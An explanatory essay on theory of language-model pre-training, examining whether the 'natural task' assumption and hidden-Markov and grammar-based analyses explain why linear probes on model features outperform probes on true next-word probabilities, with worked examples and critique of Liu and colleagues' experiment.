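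| Task | f | Φp | At most 30 probabilities | Class words | Random projection | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 87.5 | 83.3 | 82.6 | 78.7 | 67.5 | 91.4 |
| SST with prompt | 89.4 | 87.3 | 85.4 | 79.1 | 76.4 | 92.3 |
| AG News | 90.7 | 84.6 | 83.8 | 75.4 | 58.5 | 94.5 |
| AG News with prompt | 91.1 | 88.2 | 86.1 | 75.1 | 63.7 | 94.4 |

The results support the sentence-completion idea. The probabilities of 14 well-chosen words are enough to classify almost 83% of the film-review sentences correctly, and adding a prompt raises this to 85.4%. The conditional mean features do slightly better and don't require anyone to choose words. A random projection of the same length does far worse, so the word vectors must preserve differences between texts that the random projection loses.

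f beats every vector computed from the probabilities. Its lead over Φp is 4.2 points on SST and 6.1 on AG News. With a prompt, the leads shrink to 2.1 and 2.9 points. These leads are too consistent to be chance. The 0.7-point difference between Φp and the chosen words on SST could be chance, because an accuracy near 85% on 1,821 test sentences has a standard error of about 0.8 points. f's lead is larger on some tasks with more classes. It scored 97.2% on DBPedia (14 classes), compared with 88.2% for Φp, and 69.2% on Yahoo Answers (10 classes), compared with 56.7%.

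The one exception came when Saunshi and colleagues trained a slightly modified GPT-2 on Amazon product reviews. Without a prompt, Φp scored 89.7% on SST and f scored 89.4%, a difference of about five sentences. With a prompt, f was ahead again by half a point. This suggests that the size of f's lead depends on the model and its training text.

A related experiment used features that should be linear in p* by design. The Quad objective replaces log Z in the training loss with ½‖Φᵀf‖², half the sum of the squared inner products of f with the word vectors. Setting the gradient to zero gives the best features for fixed word vectors:

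f = (ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹Φp*,

where Φ is the matrix whose columns are the word vectors. These features are a linear function of p*, so a linear probe on them can never have a lower loss than the best linear probe on p*. In a model trained on IMDb reviews, Quad features scored 77.3% on SST, compared with 82.1% for f and 79.9% for Φp from an ordinarily trained model. With a prompt, the three scores were 80.7%, 83.1% and 81.1%. This fits the idea that ordinary features owe some of their accuracy to a non-linear relation with the probabilities. It is not proof, since the Quad model may simply have been further from its own optimum.

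Saunshi and colleagues acknowledge that the approximate linear relation cannot explain why f usually does better than Φp, and leave the question to future work. If the relation were exact and A were invertible, the two probes could differ only because of how they were fitted, for example because regularisation treats the two sets of weights differently. Otherwise, f's advantage must come from the non-linear part of the relation, which the theory does not describe.

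The table also does not settle the comparison between f and p*, because its probabilities are GPT-2's estimates and it does not include a probe on the full list of roughly 50,000 probabilities. The best loss of that probe cannot exceed the best loss of a probe on Φp, because every linear classifier on Φp is also a linear classifier on the full list. The experiments with artificial text address both points by using exact probabilities and every word in the vocabulary.

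### An upper bound is not a ceiling on accuracy

Theorems 4.1 and 4.2 give upper bounds on the classification loss but no lower bounds, so they don't limit how accurate a classifier can be. Suppose a task is (0.36, 5)-natural, γ is 0.1 and a model has an excess loss of 0.00001. Theorem 4.1 then guarantees a loss of at most about 0.43 for a linear classifier on the model's probabilities. A classifier on f could reach a loss of 0.10 without contradicting the theorem. It could also do much worse than 0.43, because the theorem applies to the model's probabilities and not to f.

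When ε is zero, the added term disappears and the framework guarantees only that L(p*) ≤ τ, which is the natural assumption itself. No theorem in the framework has the form L(g) ≥ L(p*) for every vector g, so Liu and colleagues' finding that trained features beat p* refutes neither theorem. The finding does bear on the quadratic assumption behind Lemma 4.3. If f reaches a lower loss than any linear rule on p* in a model that predicts perfectly, then either that assumption fails or A has no inverse. An advantage in measured accuracy is weaker evidence, because a classifier with thousands of weights may need more labelled examples than one with hundreds.

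The result counts against the idea that fitting p* fully explains why language models do well on new tasks. If a probe on f has a loss of 0.10 where the theory guarantees 0.43, the good fit explains why the loss is at most 0.43, but the further drop to 0.10 still needs an explanation. In the simulated language that Wang used, fit seemed to matter. Wang computed the vectors that made a trained output layer match the true probabilities as closely as possible, and probes on these vectors were generally more accurate than probes on the trained networks' features. The simulation did not include a probe on the true probabilities, so it doesn't show whether such a probe would do better or worse than the others.

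The guarantee also depends on the task being natural. Wu and colleagues show that a model with low pre-training loss may not perform well even on a highly structured task that depends on a simple function of the features. This is consistent with Theorem 4.1, because a simple function of the features may not be a linear function of the probabilities with moderate weights.

Saunshi and colleagues present their theory as a partial explanation. They address why next-word prediction should produce useful features, and leave aside the separate question of what the architecture and the training algorithm contribute because, they say, deep-learning theory is not yet advanced enough to give precise results about it. Their analysis treats the model as a black box, as Liu and colleagues say earlier theoretical work generally does.

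In Theorem 4.1, τ and B do not depend on the model, and γ depends only on the two collections of text, so the model affects the guarantee only through its excess loss ε. Two models with the same excess loss therefore get the same guarantee, even if one is a transformer and the other a table of word counts, or if both are transformers trained with different optimisers or for different lengths of time. Only the coefficient in Theorem 5.1 can differ between such models, because it depends on where the errors fall. In the saturation regime there are no errors, so that difference disappears too. All models then make the same predictions, and linear probes on those predictions must perform identically. If probes on the features of two such models differ in accuracy, the difference has to come from how each network arrives at its predictions, which the framework leaves out.

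## For what kind of text can the assumption be proved?

Saunshi and colleagues prove their guarantees only for natural tasks, and they hypothesize that the tasks people care about are natural. Wei and colleagues derive a version of this hypothesis for masked models from assumptions about how the text arose. They assume that a random process with hidden variables generates the text and that the label depends on those variables. They then show when the true probabilities of a missing word contain enough information about the hidden variables for a linear rule to find the label.

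### Text with hidden states

The simplest process studied is a hidden Markov model (HMM). Each position in a text has a hidden state, which is one of a fixed set and never appears in the text. The state determines the probabilities of the word at its position and of the state at the next position. Given the state at a position, the words before it provide no further information about the words after it.

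For example, let the states be two topics, farm and sea, which can change from one word to the next. A topic persists to the next position with probability 0.9, both topics are equally likely at the start, and the vocabulary has three words with these probabilities:

| Word | Farm | Sea |
|---|---|---|
| hen | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| gull | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| boat | 0.1 | 0.6 |

These numbers form the emission matrix, W, which has a row for each word and a column for each state.

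A reader who knows the process can calculate the posterior q over a hidden state, which lists the probability of each possible state given the text. For example, the text might be the single word "hen", and the hidden state might be the topic at the position just before it. If that topic was the farm, the next word is "hen" with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64. If it was the sea, the probability is 0.16. The two topics were equally likely beforehand, so q = (0.8, 0.2) for the farm and the sea.

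Wei and colleagues consider tasks in which the label is +1 if μ · q is positive and −1 otherwise. The vector q is the posterior over the state just before the first word, and μ contains one weight for each state. With μ = (1, −1), the label is +1 if the farm is more likely than the sea.

This still assumes linearity, but over hidden states instead of words. The assumption excludes a label such as "the topic is uncertain", for the same reason that no single cut-off could separate certain from uncertain cases in the language of "worm" and "bus". The remaining step is to prove that a linear rule on q becomes a linear rule on p*.

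### From word probabilities back to the posterior

Put a gap at the position before the text. The missing word depends on the visible text only through the hidden state at the gap, so its probability is an average over the possible states:

p*(w | s) = Σ P(w | h) P(h | s), summed over all states h.

In matrix form, p* = Wq, which is Proposition 3.4 of Wei and colleagues applied to an HMM. For the text "hen", the probability of "hen" in the gap is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.58, and the full distribution is p* = (0.58, 0.22, 0.20).

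The next step reverses the multiplication. If the columns of W are linearly independent, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others, there is a matrix W† for which W†W is the identity. Then W†p* = W†Wq = q, and

μ · q = μ · W†p* = v · p*, where v = (W†)ᵀμ.

The weights v depend on the process and the task but not on the text, so this is an ordinary linear rule on p*.

In the example, weights that recover the probability of the farm must give a score of 1 on the farm column of W and 0 on the sea column. The weights (1.463, 0, −0.244) do this, up to rounding. Applied to p*, they give 1.463 × 0.58 − 0.244 × 0.20 = 0.80, the correct posterior. They also work for any other text. For the text "boat", p* is (0.229, 0.279, 0.493) and the score is 0.21, again the posterior probability of the farm.

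Wei and colleagues call the independence of the columns a non-degeneracy condition. They prove in Theorem 3.3 that, under this condition, a linear rule on p* gives the correct label for every text the HMM can generate. A probe on a trained model's features can then at best match that rule. The advantage that Liu, Xie and colleagues found for features must therefore come from text or tasks that do not meet the theorem's conditions, or from the difficulty of fitting the right weights. Their reported look-up table test used a different kind of grammar, so it does not contradict the theorem.

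The gap has to be an extra blank in front of the text because the prediction at any position ignores the word at that position. If the mask covers the only word in the text, p* is (0.40, 0.25, 0.35) whether that word is "hen" or "boat", so no rule can recover the label. With a blank in front, the prediction can use the whole text. The blank also shifts the text one position to the right, but this makes no difference here because both topics are equally common at every position.

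### Nearly identical columns

Theorem 3.3 guarantees the correct label but puts no limit on the weights, which Definition 3.1 caps at B. Suppose two words have probabilities 0.51 and 0.49 in one state, and 0.49 and 0.51 in the other. The columns are independent, so the theorem applies, but the weights that recover the probability of the first state are 25.5 and −24.5. If a model's prediction shifts 0.01 of probability from one word to the other, the score changes by 0.5. In the language of "hen", "gull" and "boat", shifting 0.01 from "boat" to "hen" changes the score by only 0.017.

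The smallest singular value of W measures how close the columns of W are to being linearly dependent. The smaller it is, the larger the weights may have to be. Smallest singular values also matter for learning an HMM from data, which Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2008) note is computationally hard in general. In *A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models*, they prove that an efficient algorithm exists if the smallest singular values of the HMM's matrices are bounded away from zero.

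*Masked prediction tasks* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) uses the same independence condition as Theorem 3.3 to study what can be learned about an HMM from masked prediction. Liu, Hsu and colleagues explain that they need no such bound because they work with exact probabilities and make no claims about robustness or finite samples. Theorem 3.3 has the same limitation. It proves that suitable weights exist for the exact p*, but a trained model's approximate probabilities may be too inaccurate for those weights to work.

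### More states than words

W has one row for each word, so it can't have more independent columns than there are words in the vocabulary. An HMM with more states than words therefore always violates the condition.

The language with a farm, a sea and a harbour was one example, with three topics but only two words. The same problem arises when three states have emission probabilities of (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5). If the text rules out the third state and leaves the first two equally likely, q is (0.5, 0.5, 0). If the text makes the third state certain, q is (0, 0, 1). Both give p* = (0.5, 0.5), so no probe on p* can distinguish them.

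A linear rule can still solve some tasks in this language. For example, it can determine which of the first two states is more likely, because the probability of the first word minus that of the second equals 0.8 times the difference between the first two entries of q. In general, an exact linear rule exists whenever μ is a weighted sum of the rows of W. The non-degeneracy condition ensures this for every μ, which is more than any single task requires.

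The joint distribution of several words can also contain information that the distribution of one word lacks. If the hidden state stays the same for two positions and both words are missing, the two words match with probability 0.5 when the state is the third, and 0.82 when it is equally likely to be the first or the second. *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (2023) describes a class of HMMs with more states than words in which the probabilities of short windows of words distinguish all the states. The required window length grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

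But a masked model outputs a separate distribution for each gap, and in this example each gap is 50:50 in both cases, so joining the two distributions end to end would not help. Liu, Hsu and colleagues find a similar difference when they try to recover the HMM's own parameters. Predicting one word from another does not determine the parameters, even with several such pairs, but predicting two words jointly from a third can.

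### A trained prompt that rules states out

Prompt tuning is another way to avoid the condition. The user places one or more vectors before the text's word vectors and adjusts them on labelled examples, keeping the network's parameters fixed. Unlike the prompts "This movie is" and "It was ___", these vectors need not correspond to any words.

In an HMM, a visible word affects the predictions only through its row of W, which lists how likely each state is to emit it. Wei and colleagues therefore treat a trained prompt as an invented word whose row can contain any numbers from 0 to 1. If a state's entry is 0, that state can never emit the invented word, so seeing the word rules the state out.

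The input is now the invented word, then a blank, then the text. Let r(h) be the probability that state h follows the invented word, and π(h) the usual probability of that state. By Bayes' rule, the probability of state h at the blank is proportional to

r(h) q(h) / π(h).

If r(h) is nonzero only for a small set of states, the distribution at the blank mixes only the columns of W for those states. When these columns are linearly independent, a linear rule can recover q(h) for each of these states, up to a shared positive factor. The factor does not change the sign of μ · q, so the label is still correct.

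In the earlier example with three states, suppose the task is to decide whether the first state is more likely than the third. The posteriors (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) require different labels but give the same p*. If a prompt rules out the second state, only the first state remains in the first case, and the distribution at the blank becomes (0.9, 0.1). In the second case it stays at (0.5, 0.5), so a linear rule can now separate the two.

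Theorem 3.6 gives two conditions under which the assumption can be proved. First, the label must depend only on a set of essential states whose columns in W are linearly independent. Second, the process must be able to move in one step from some group of states to all the essential states and to no others. The second condition is needed because the prompt acts on the position before the blank. If every state can follow every other, no prompt can exclude any of them from the blank.

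Theorem 3.6 also assumes more about the network than Theorem 3.3 does. The true conditional distribution is undefined for an invented word that never occurs in the text, so pre-training alone does not determine how a model responds to one. Wei and colleagues assume that the network processes the invented word's vector as an exact inference algorithm for the HMM would. Theorem 3.6 is therefore not about linear rules on p* for the original text. A look-up table of the true probabilities has no entry for the invented word, so it could not benefit from prompt tuning.

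### A memory that lasts for the whole text

In an ordinary HMM, the current hidden state's influence on later states fades quickly. In the language of "hen", "gull" and "boat", the topic twenty words later matches the current one with probability 50.6%, barely above chance. Real documents, however, often keep the same subject, setting or main character throughout.

Wei and colleagues therefore add a memory of several cells. The process fills the cells before the first word and never changes them. At each position, the hidden state selects a cell to read and determines the grammatical role of the word. The word's probabilities depend on the state and the content of that cell. The downstream label depends linearly on the posterior over the content of one particular cell.

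Treating every combination of memory contents and hidden state as a single state of a large HMM would require at least as many words as combinations under Theorem 3.3, and five cells with ten possible contents each already have 100,000 combinations. Theorem 4.3 avoids this requirement by using the fact that each word reads only one cell. For a set of states that read the relevant cell, it requires independent columns only for pairs of one such state and one possible content. It also requires that no mixture of these columns equal a mixture of the remaining ones, unless both are zero.

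The classifier in this theorem includes an attention head, a component that scores every position in the text and takes its input from those with the highest scores. For example, let the memory hold the topic, farm or sea, for the whole text. Add the word "the" to the vocabulary, and let each position be either a noun slot, which reads the memory, or an article slot, which always contains "the". The classifier then works as follows:

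1. It scores each position by the total probability of "hen", "gull" and "boat". This equals the probability that the position is a noun slot.
2. It selects a position where the score is 1. There the missing word can only be a noun, and the earlier weights (1.463, 0, −0.244), with 0 for "the", return the posterior probability of the farm given all the other words.
3. It corrects for the word that actually stands at that position, which p* ignores. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the probability of each topic by the probability of the visible word under that topic.

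The guarantee covers only texts with at least one position where the other words determine that the state is in the chosen set. Because any such position will do, this condition is easier to satisfy than one on a fixed position. But a rule that chooses a different position for each text is not linear in p*. Theorem 4.3 therefore shows that the true probabilities contain the label in an accessible form, but it does not establish the natural assumption in its original, linear sense. Wei and colleagues also prove a guarantee for prompt tuning on text from the memory model.

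### Experiments on generated text

The theorems assume exact probabilities, which a trained network only approximates. Wei and colleagues therefore trained BERT-like masked models on text from randomly generated HMMs with a vocabulary of 10 symbols. Each downstream input had 129 positions, with the first masked. They computed the exact posterior over the hidden state at the masked position and labelled each input by applying a linear rule to that posterior.

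The first experiment varied the number of hidden states from 4 to 30. A linear classifier received the model's predicted probabilities for the masked first position, with the text either unmodified or preceded by a trained prompt of 20 vectors. Prompt tuning was clearly more accurate for every number of states. Consistent with Theorem 3.6, its advantage was greatest with more than 10 states, where the columns of W cannot be independent.

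Prompt tuning's advantage with fewer than 10 states needs another explanation, because random columns are then almost certain to be linearly independent. By Theorem 3.3, a linear rule on exact probabilities would need no prompt. Two likely causes are errors in the model's predictions and columns so similar that the rule needs large weights, which magnify those errors. Prompt tuning also has more parameters to fit to the labels, so it may have succeeded without ruling out states.

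The second experiment used an attention head on the frozen model to compare text from ordinary HMMs with text from memory-augmented HMMs. Accuracy was close to 100% at all sizes for the memory-augmented HMMs and lower for the ordinary ones. This agrees with the prediction that information stored for the whole text is easier to recover than a state that soon changes.

Neither experiment compared a linear probe on the exact p* with one on the trained model's features. This comparison was possible, because Wei and colleagues had already computed the posterior for the labels, and multiplying it by W gives p*. It would have been a useful control with fewer than 10 states, where the best linear rule on p* is in theory perfectly accurate. Any shortfall in a fitted probe's accuracy would then measure how hard the weights are to learn.

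### How closely does real language fit these conditions?

A state in an HMM has to carry everything about the preceding words that affects the following ones. If that includes fifteen independent yes-or-no facts, such as whether the sentence is a question or whether the narrator is angry, there are 32,768 possible states, more than the roughly 30,000 tokens in BERT's vocabulary. So it is reasonable for Wei and colleagues to expect more states than words in realistic language.

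They cite *Scaling Hidden Markov Language Models* (Chiu and Rush, 2020), which fitted very large HMMs to real text. Chiu and Rush trained one with 32,768 states on the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss (lower is better), kept falling as the number of states rose to 65,536, although each increase helped less than the one before.

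Chiu and Rush divided the states of these models into 128 groups of 256 and let each word occur in only one group. The independence condition therefore fails if any group has fewer than 256 words. On the Penn Treebank, the groups average only 78 words, so the condition fails by a wide margin. Their other corpus, WikiText-2, has about 33,000 words, but that is still only about 260 per group, so the condition fails there too if any group is slightly smaller than average.

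Other attempts to scale HMMs have had more mixed results. *Dynamic Programming in Rank Space* (2022) also reports that perplexity on the Penn Treebank tends to fall as the number of states grows. But *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) fitted HMMs to the output of a language model and found that an HMM with 16,384 states and restricted transitions did not do significantly better than an unrestricted one with 1,024 states that required a similar amount of computation.

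These results do not show how many states an HMM would need to describe language fully, because none of the models comes close to doing so. The 32,768-state HMM had a test perplexity of 116.0 on the Penn Treebank, compared with 57.3 for a strong recurrent neural network of the time. An HMM could match any distribution over texts of limited length by using a separate state for every possible beginning of a text. It would then have vastly more states than words, so Theorem 3.3 cannot apply to this exact description of language.

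Theorem 3.6 is of limited help for such a model because it requires the label to depend on few states. If each state combines fifteen yes-or-no facts, a label that concerns only one of them depends on all 32,768 states. The memory model is more plausible because it stores lasting facts in separate cells. However, it still assumes that these facts are chosen before the first word and never change, whereas a story can change its setting halfway through.

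A task can still be natural when all of these conditions fail. If some weighting of the vocabulary tracks the one relevant fact regardless of the other fourteen, then μ is a weighted sum of the rows of W, and a linear rule on p* gives the label exactly. For sentiment, this would mean that the weighted probabilities of words such as "brilliant" and "dull" shift with the writer's opinion by the same total amount in every kind of sentence. This is plausibly true approximately, particularly with a good prompt, but the theorems of Wei and colleagues do not derive it from the structure of language.

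## What happened when the true probabilities were used as features?

Liu and colleagues ran the comparison that Wei and colleagues had left out, using text from a probabilistic grammar instead of a hidden Markov model.

Liu and colleagues describe the probe on p* as a test of a hypothetical model, the look-up table, whose features at each position are the true conditional probabilities. An output layer that passes these on unchanged makes perfect predictions, so the look-up table has the lowest possible pre-training loss. (A softmax layer would need their logarithms instead.) They note that a sufficiently large transformer could implement such a model. They did not have to build one, because the probe needs only the probabilities, which they could compute from the grammar.

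### Sentences from a grammar

A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) generates a sentence by starting with one symbol and replacing it with two others, picked according to fixed probabilities. It does the same to each new symbol until only words remain. The replacements form a tree, with the starting symbol at the top and the words at the bottom. Like the states of an HMM, the symbols never appear in the text. But a symbol can cover a stretch of neighbouring words, called its span, whereas an HMM state belongs to a single position.

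Liu and colleagues used a grammar with 50 symbols, 200 words and randomly generated rules. Its trees have at most six levels. If every symbol splits in two, the sixth level has 32 items, so a sentence has at most 32 words. The training text had 20 million sentences and 340 million words, an average of 17 words per sentence, so many trees must have been smaller than full size.

Each downstream task is to predict which of the 50 symbols is at a given position in the tree. The symbol spans 32 words in Task A (the whole sentence in a full tree), 16 in Task B, and 8 in Task C. The top symbol must vary between sentences, or Task A would need no classifier. Liu and colleagues see these symbols as stand-ins for properties such as sentiment and syntax, which also shape a text without appearing in it.

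### How the inside algorithm gives p*

To find p* for a gap, one needs the probability of the complete sentence with each possible word in the gap. Many different trees can produce the same sentence, and the inside algorithm adds up their probabilities without listing them. For each symbol and each stretch of words, it computes the probability that the symbol generates exactly those words. For a single word, this is the probability of the rule that turns the symbol into the word. For a stretch from position i to position j,

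inside(A, i, j) = Σ P(A → B C) · inside(B, i, k) · inside(C, k + 1, j),

with the sum running over all pairs of symbols B and C and all places k to split the stretch. The algorithm starts with single words and moves on to longer stretches, so each sum uses values it has already computed.

For example, suppose the top symbol T becomes X Y with probability 0.7 and Y X with probability 0.3. X becomes "hen" with probability 0.9 and "boat" with 0.1, while Y becomes "hen" with probability 0.2 and "boat" with 0.8. The sentence "hen boat" then has probability

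0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.510.

By the same calculation, "boat boat" has probability 0.080. If the first word is missing and the second is "boat", dividing the probabilities of "hen boat" and "boat boat" by their sum gives p* = 86% for "hen" and 14% for "boat". In the grammar that Liu and colleagues used, a 32-word sentence requires 6,400 such probabilities, one for each possible word at each position.

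*Transparency at the Source* derives a shorter way to compute p*, which also uses the words outside each stretch. The formula averages the word distributions of the symbols that could stand directly above the gap, weighting each symbol by its probability given the other words. In the example, the second word "boat" makes it 95% likely that X stands above the gap. Averaging the two word distributions with weights of 95% and 5% again gives 86% for "hen". Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, prove that this combined procedure, the inside-outside algorithm, reaches the lowest possible masked-prediction loss on text generated from a grammar.

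### Labels and probes

The correct label in each task is the most probable symbol given the words in the span, even if the grammar used a different one. The label is therefore a fixed function of the text, so some classifier could in principle score 100%.

According to the instructions Liu and colleagues published with their code, the labels come from CYK, a standard parsing algorithm. This leaves some doubt about whether the "most probable" symbol is the one with the best single tree or the one with the highest total probability over all its trees. *Parsing Inside-Out* explains that CYK closely resembles the inside algorithm, which computes the total, and that a small change makes the inside algorithm return the probability of the best tree instead. The two can disagree. For example, if one symbol could have produced the words through a single tree with probability 0.003, and another through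 two trees with probability 0.002 each, the first has the best tree but the second has the higher total, 0.004. Since p* sums over all trees, labels based on the best tree would match it slightly less well. But the transformer also learned to predict p*, so this probably affects both sides of the comparison.

Each task had 100,000 labelled sentences. Liu and colleagues joined the vectors from all positions end to end and trained a 50-class linear classifier on them. They used AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.001 and 100 passes through the data. The main transformer had 235 million parameters and produced 1,024 features per position, or 32,768 numbers for a full-length sentence of 32 positions. The look-up table gave 200 probabilities per position, or 6,400 numbers for the same sentence.

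### The result

| Vector given to the probe | Pre-training loss | Task A (%) | Task B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the 235M transformer | 3.204 | 89.9 ± 0.3 | 49.2 ± 0.8 |
| True conditional distribution (look-up table) | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

A linear probe on the transformer's features scored 18.7 points higher on Task A and 9.5 points higher on Task B than a probe on the true probabilities, p*, from the look-up table, although the transformer's predictions were slightly worse than the table's. On Task A, the probe on p* made nearly three times as many errors as the probe on the features. Probes on the features of an adversarially trained transformer, which Liu and colleagues had deliberately made worse at the downstream tasks, also scored higher than the probe on p* on both tasks.

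The probe on p* reached 71.2% accuracy. Guessing would give 2% if all 50 symbols were equally common, so the probe clearly extracted a lot of information. If they were not equally common, always guessing the most common symbol would give more than 2%, but Liu and colleagues do not report how often that symbol occurs.

The scores also help show whether these tasks are natural. The words determine the label, so ambiguous labels cannot explain the error rates of 28.8% and 60.3%. If the fitted probe came close to the best linear rule on p*, then Task A is only partly natural, and Task B clearly is not. The theorems of Saunshi and colleagues guarantee little for a task that is not natural, so the features' accuracy on Task B would need another explanation.

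### What the preprint and the published paper conclude

In their October 2022 preprint, Liu and colleagues infer from this comparison that "learning the conditional probability well cannot fully explain the success of language models". They add that the natural assumption cannot fully explain the models' performance either. The word "fully" matters because a linear rule on p* still got most of Task A right.

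The version published in 2023 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, has the same numbers but presents them differently. In the introduction, Liu and colleagues list the look-up table among the models that do worse on downstream tasks despite an equally good pre-training loss. In the main text, they no longer mention the natural assumption and use the look-up table only to support their wider argument that models with the same loss can differ in how useful they are. In an appendix on related work, they still write that, "somewhat surprisingly", a linear probe on the features beats one on the true probabilities, and still conclude that architecture and optimisation contribute something beyond the natural assumption. In a shorter workshop paper from 2022, they report the same numbers, say that the look-up table "performs the worst", and draw no conclusion about the natural assumption in the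 main text.

The claim is therefore less prominent in the published paper, but Liu and colleagues did not withdraw it.

### Do the two probes see the same words?

The doubts below come from how Liu and colleagues describe the experiment, not from published criticism. The calculations are rough.

The most serious doubt is that the two kinds of probe may have had different information. The distribution p* at a position does not depend on the word there, so Liu and colleagues describe the look-up table as a model whose input is the masked sentence. The transformer, however, apparently received the complete sentence. The instructions for the code describe joining the features of all tokens and mention no masking at this stage. The features at each position can therefore reflect the word there as well as all the others.

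In an extreme case, this difference would determine whether a probe can recover the top symbol at all. Suppose the symbol affects only the first word, which is "hen" under one symbol and "boat" under another, and both symbols are equally common. The other words contain no information about the symbol, so p* at the first position is always 50:50 between "hen" and "boat", and the first word has no effect on p* at any other position. A probe on p* could then only guess the symbol, while a probe on the words would always be right.

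A word usually changes which words are likely at other positions. In the language of two-word sentences about the farm and the sea, p* gives "hen" a 68% probability as the first word if the second word is "hen" and 32% if it is "boat". The distribution at each position therefore identifies the word at the other, and a linear rule on the two joined distributions can recover the whole sentence. In a 32-word sentence, however, one word's effect on the other distributions depends on the remaining words, so a linear rule with fixed weights may be unable to recover that word.

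Zhao and colleagues provide evidence that trained features keep the visible word in a form a linear rule can use. They trained masked models on sentences from a grammar based on the Penn Treebank. They then randomly assigned one of three labels to each word in the vocabulary and trained linear probes to predict the label of the word at a given position. A probe can do this better than chance only if the vector contains information about that word. On English sentences, a probe on the last of 12 layers was right 60.8% of the time, compared with 75.8% for a probe on the vectors that enter the first layer. With three equally common labels, guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

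Results from the smallest transformer that Liu and colleagues trained also suggest that access to the words matters. They report that on Task B the look-up table did worse than every normally trained transformer in a series starting at 2 million parameters. The smallest model has one layer and 64 features per position, and nearly all of its parameters are word vectors, because the code uses BERT's vocabulary of roughly 30,000 tokens for a language that needs only 200. One layer can compute some useful combinations of words, but it is surprising that its features beat exact probabilities, which take the whole grammar into account. One likely reason is that the probe can read the words from the model's features.

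On the other hand, a probe may get little from the words alone. Zhao and colleagues also used linear probes to reconstruct the trees of sentences, and scored the overlap with the correct trees from 0 to 100. On sentences from the grammar, the best layer of their 12-layer model scored 71.3, while the vectors that enter the first layer scored below 41. The improvement came from what the network computed from the context. But reconstructing a tree's shape is a different task from naming one of its symbols, so this does not show how a probe on words alone would do on Tasks A and B.

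Liu and colleagues could find out by running that probe, with each word coded as a list of 199 zeros and a single 1. Adding the same code to p* would supply the information that the look-up table may lack. This works exactly for a simple two-class task. Suppose the label is whichever of the farm and the sea is more probable given all the words, and let q be the probability of the farm given all the words except one. If the remaining word is "hen", it multiplies the odds of the farm by four, so the label should be "farm" whenever q is above 0.2. If the word is "boat", q must be above 0.8. A linear rule can match both thresholds by starting with q − 0.5, adding 0.3 for "hen" or subtracting 0.3 for "boat", and choosing "farm" when the result is positive. The rule is also linear in p*, because the probability of "hen" in p* is 0.2 + 0.6q. With 50 classes the correction is no longer a simple addition,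 but the extra inputs could still help considerably.

The opposite control would restrict the transformer by masking each position in turn and keeping only the feature vector at the masked position. The softmax layer turns these features, f(s), into an estimate of p*. The pre-training loss depends directly only on the final feature vectors at positions where the model has to predict a word. Training does not require the vectors at other positions to produce accurate probabilities, so a loss of 3.204 is weak evidence about most of the vectors that the probe used. If masked features still scored close to 90% on Task A, the difference in visible words could not explain their advantage.

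The original comparison is fair enough for someone who wants to classify texts, since a user would give the model the whole text. It is a less fair test of the natural assumption, because every distribution in the look-up table leaves out one word of the text. In the definition Saunshi and colleagues use, p* predicts the word after the text and so depends on every word in it.

### Was the probe on p* trained well enough?

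Low accuracy may mean that no linear rule on p* does well, or only that training did not find a good one. There is some reason to worry about the second possibility, because the inputs are small. With 200 words, the average entry of p* is 0.005. A loss of 3.196 corresponds to an even choice among about 24 words, so the likely words typically have probabilities of only a few per cent. A transformer normalises its features at every layer, and their entries are usually around 1 in size.

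A probe needs a large weight to use a small difference in probability, and the training procedure limits how large a weight can become. AdamW normally changes each weight by at most about the learning rate, here 0.001, at each step. Liu and colleagues' example command for probes uses batches of 512 sentences, so 100 passes over 100,000 sentences take about 19,500 steps. A weight could therefore reach about 20 at most, or about 10 if the learning rate falls steadily to zero, as it seems to in the example command. With a weight of 20, a symbol that raises the probability of some word by 0.001 changes the score by only 0.02.

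This worry has good answers. AdamW adjusts its steps to the usual size of each gradient, so small inputs do not slow it down as they would slow ordinary gradient descent. A probe can also add up evidence from 32 positions. The definition of a natural task allows only moderate weights, so a probe that cannot use weights in the thousands is a reasonable test of the natural assumption, even if it underestimates how well the best linear rule on p* could perform.

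Rescaling each entry of p*, by subtracting its average over the training sentences and dividing by its standard deviation, would remove most of the remaining doubt. This change is linear, so it would make good weights easier to reach without changing the best achievable loss L(p*). Taking logarithms would also enlarge differences between small probabilities, but it is not a linear change and would test a different vector. Another option is to keep training until the loss stops falling, because a linear classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss has no false minima where training could get stuck.

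Accuracy on the training sentences would also help identify the cause. If a fully trained probe still got only about 71% of them right on Task A, the problem would be the limits of linear rules on p*. If it got nearly all of them right but failed on new sentences, the problem would be too few examples for its 320,000 weights.

The probe on the features has even more weights, about 1.6 million, which could have given it an unfair advantage. To address this, Liu and colleagues used a random projection to reduce the joined vectors to 512 numbers, and found that it did not affect the final performance. A probe on 512 numbers has only 25,600 weights, far fewer than the unprojected probe on p*, so the features' lead does not come from a larger probe. They do not say that they did the same for the look-up table, but that test would mainly show whether the table's probe has too many weights for the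 number of examples.

### One grammar and two tasks

The look-up table's scores have no error bars, but chance is unlikely to explain the gaps. Even if Liu and colleagues tested the probes on only 1,000 sentences, the difference between two accuracies would have a standard error of about 2 points, and the observed differences are 18.7 and 9.5 points. The missing error bars also matter little because the transformer's error bars show how much the result varies over five random starts of the probe, and a fully trained linear probe should vary little between starts.

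Separate pre-training runs may vary more. On Task B, a 9M-parameter transformer scored 40.4% in one series of experiments, only 0.7 points above the look-up table, while a model of the same size and shape scored more than 42.3% in another series. A small model's lead can therefore be within the variation between runs, and the 9.5-point lead of the 235M model doesn't measure how much better features are than p* in general.

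The other limitation is that all the results come from a single grammar with random rules. A different grammar might produce a larger gap, a smaller one, or none. In the two-topic example, a linear rule on the joined distributions can recover every word, so a linear rule can also solve any task that is linear in the words. Repeating the test with ten random grammars would show how much the gap varies, and adding Task C would take little extra work. Liu and colleagues report that the 235M model scored 55.7% on Task C but give no figure for the look-up table.

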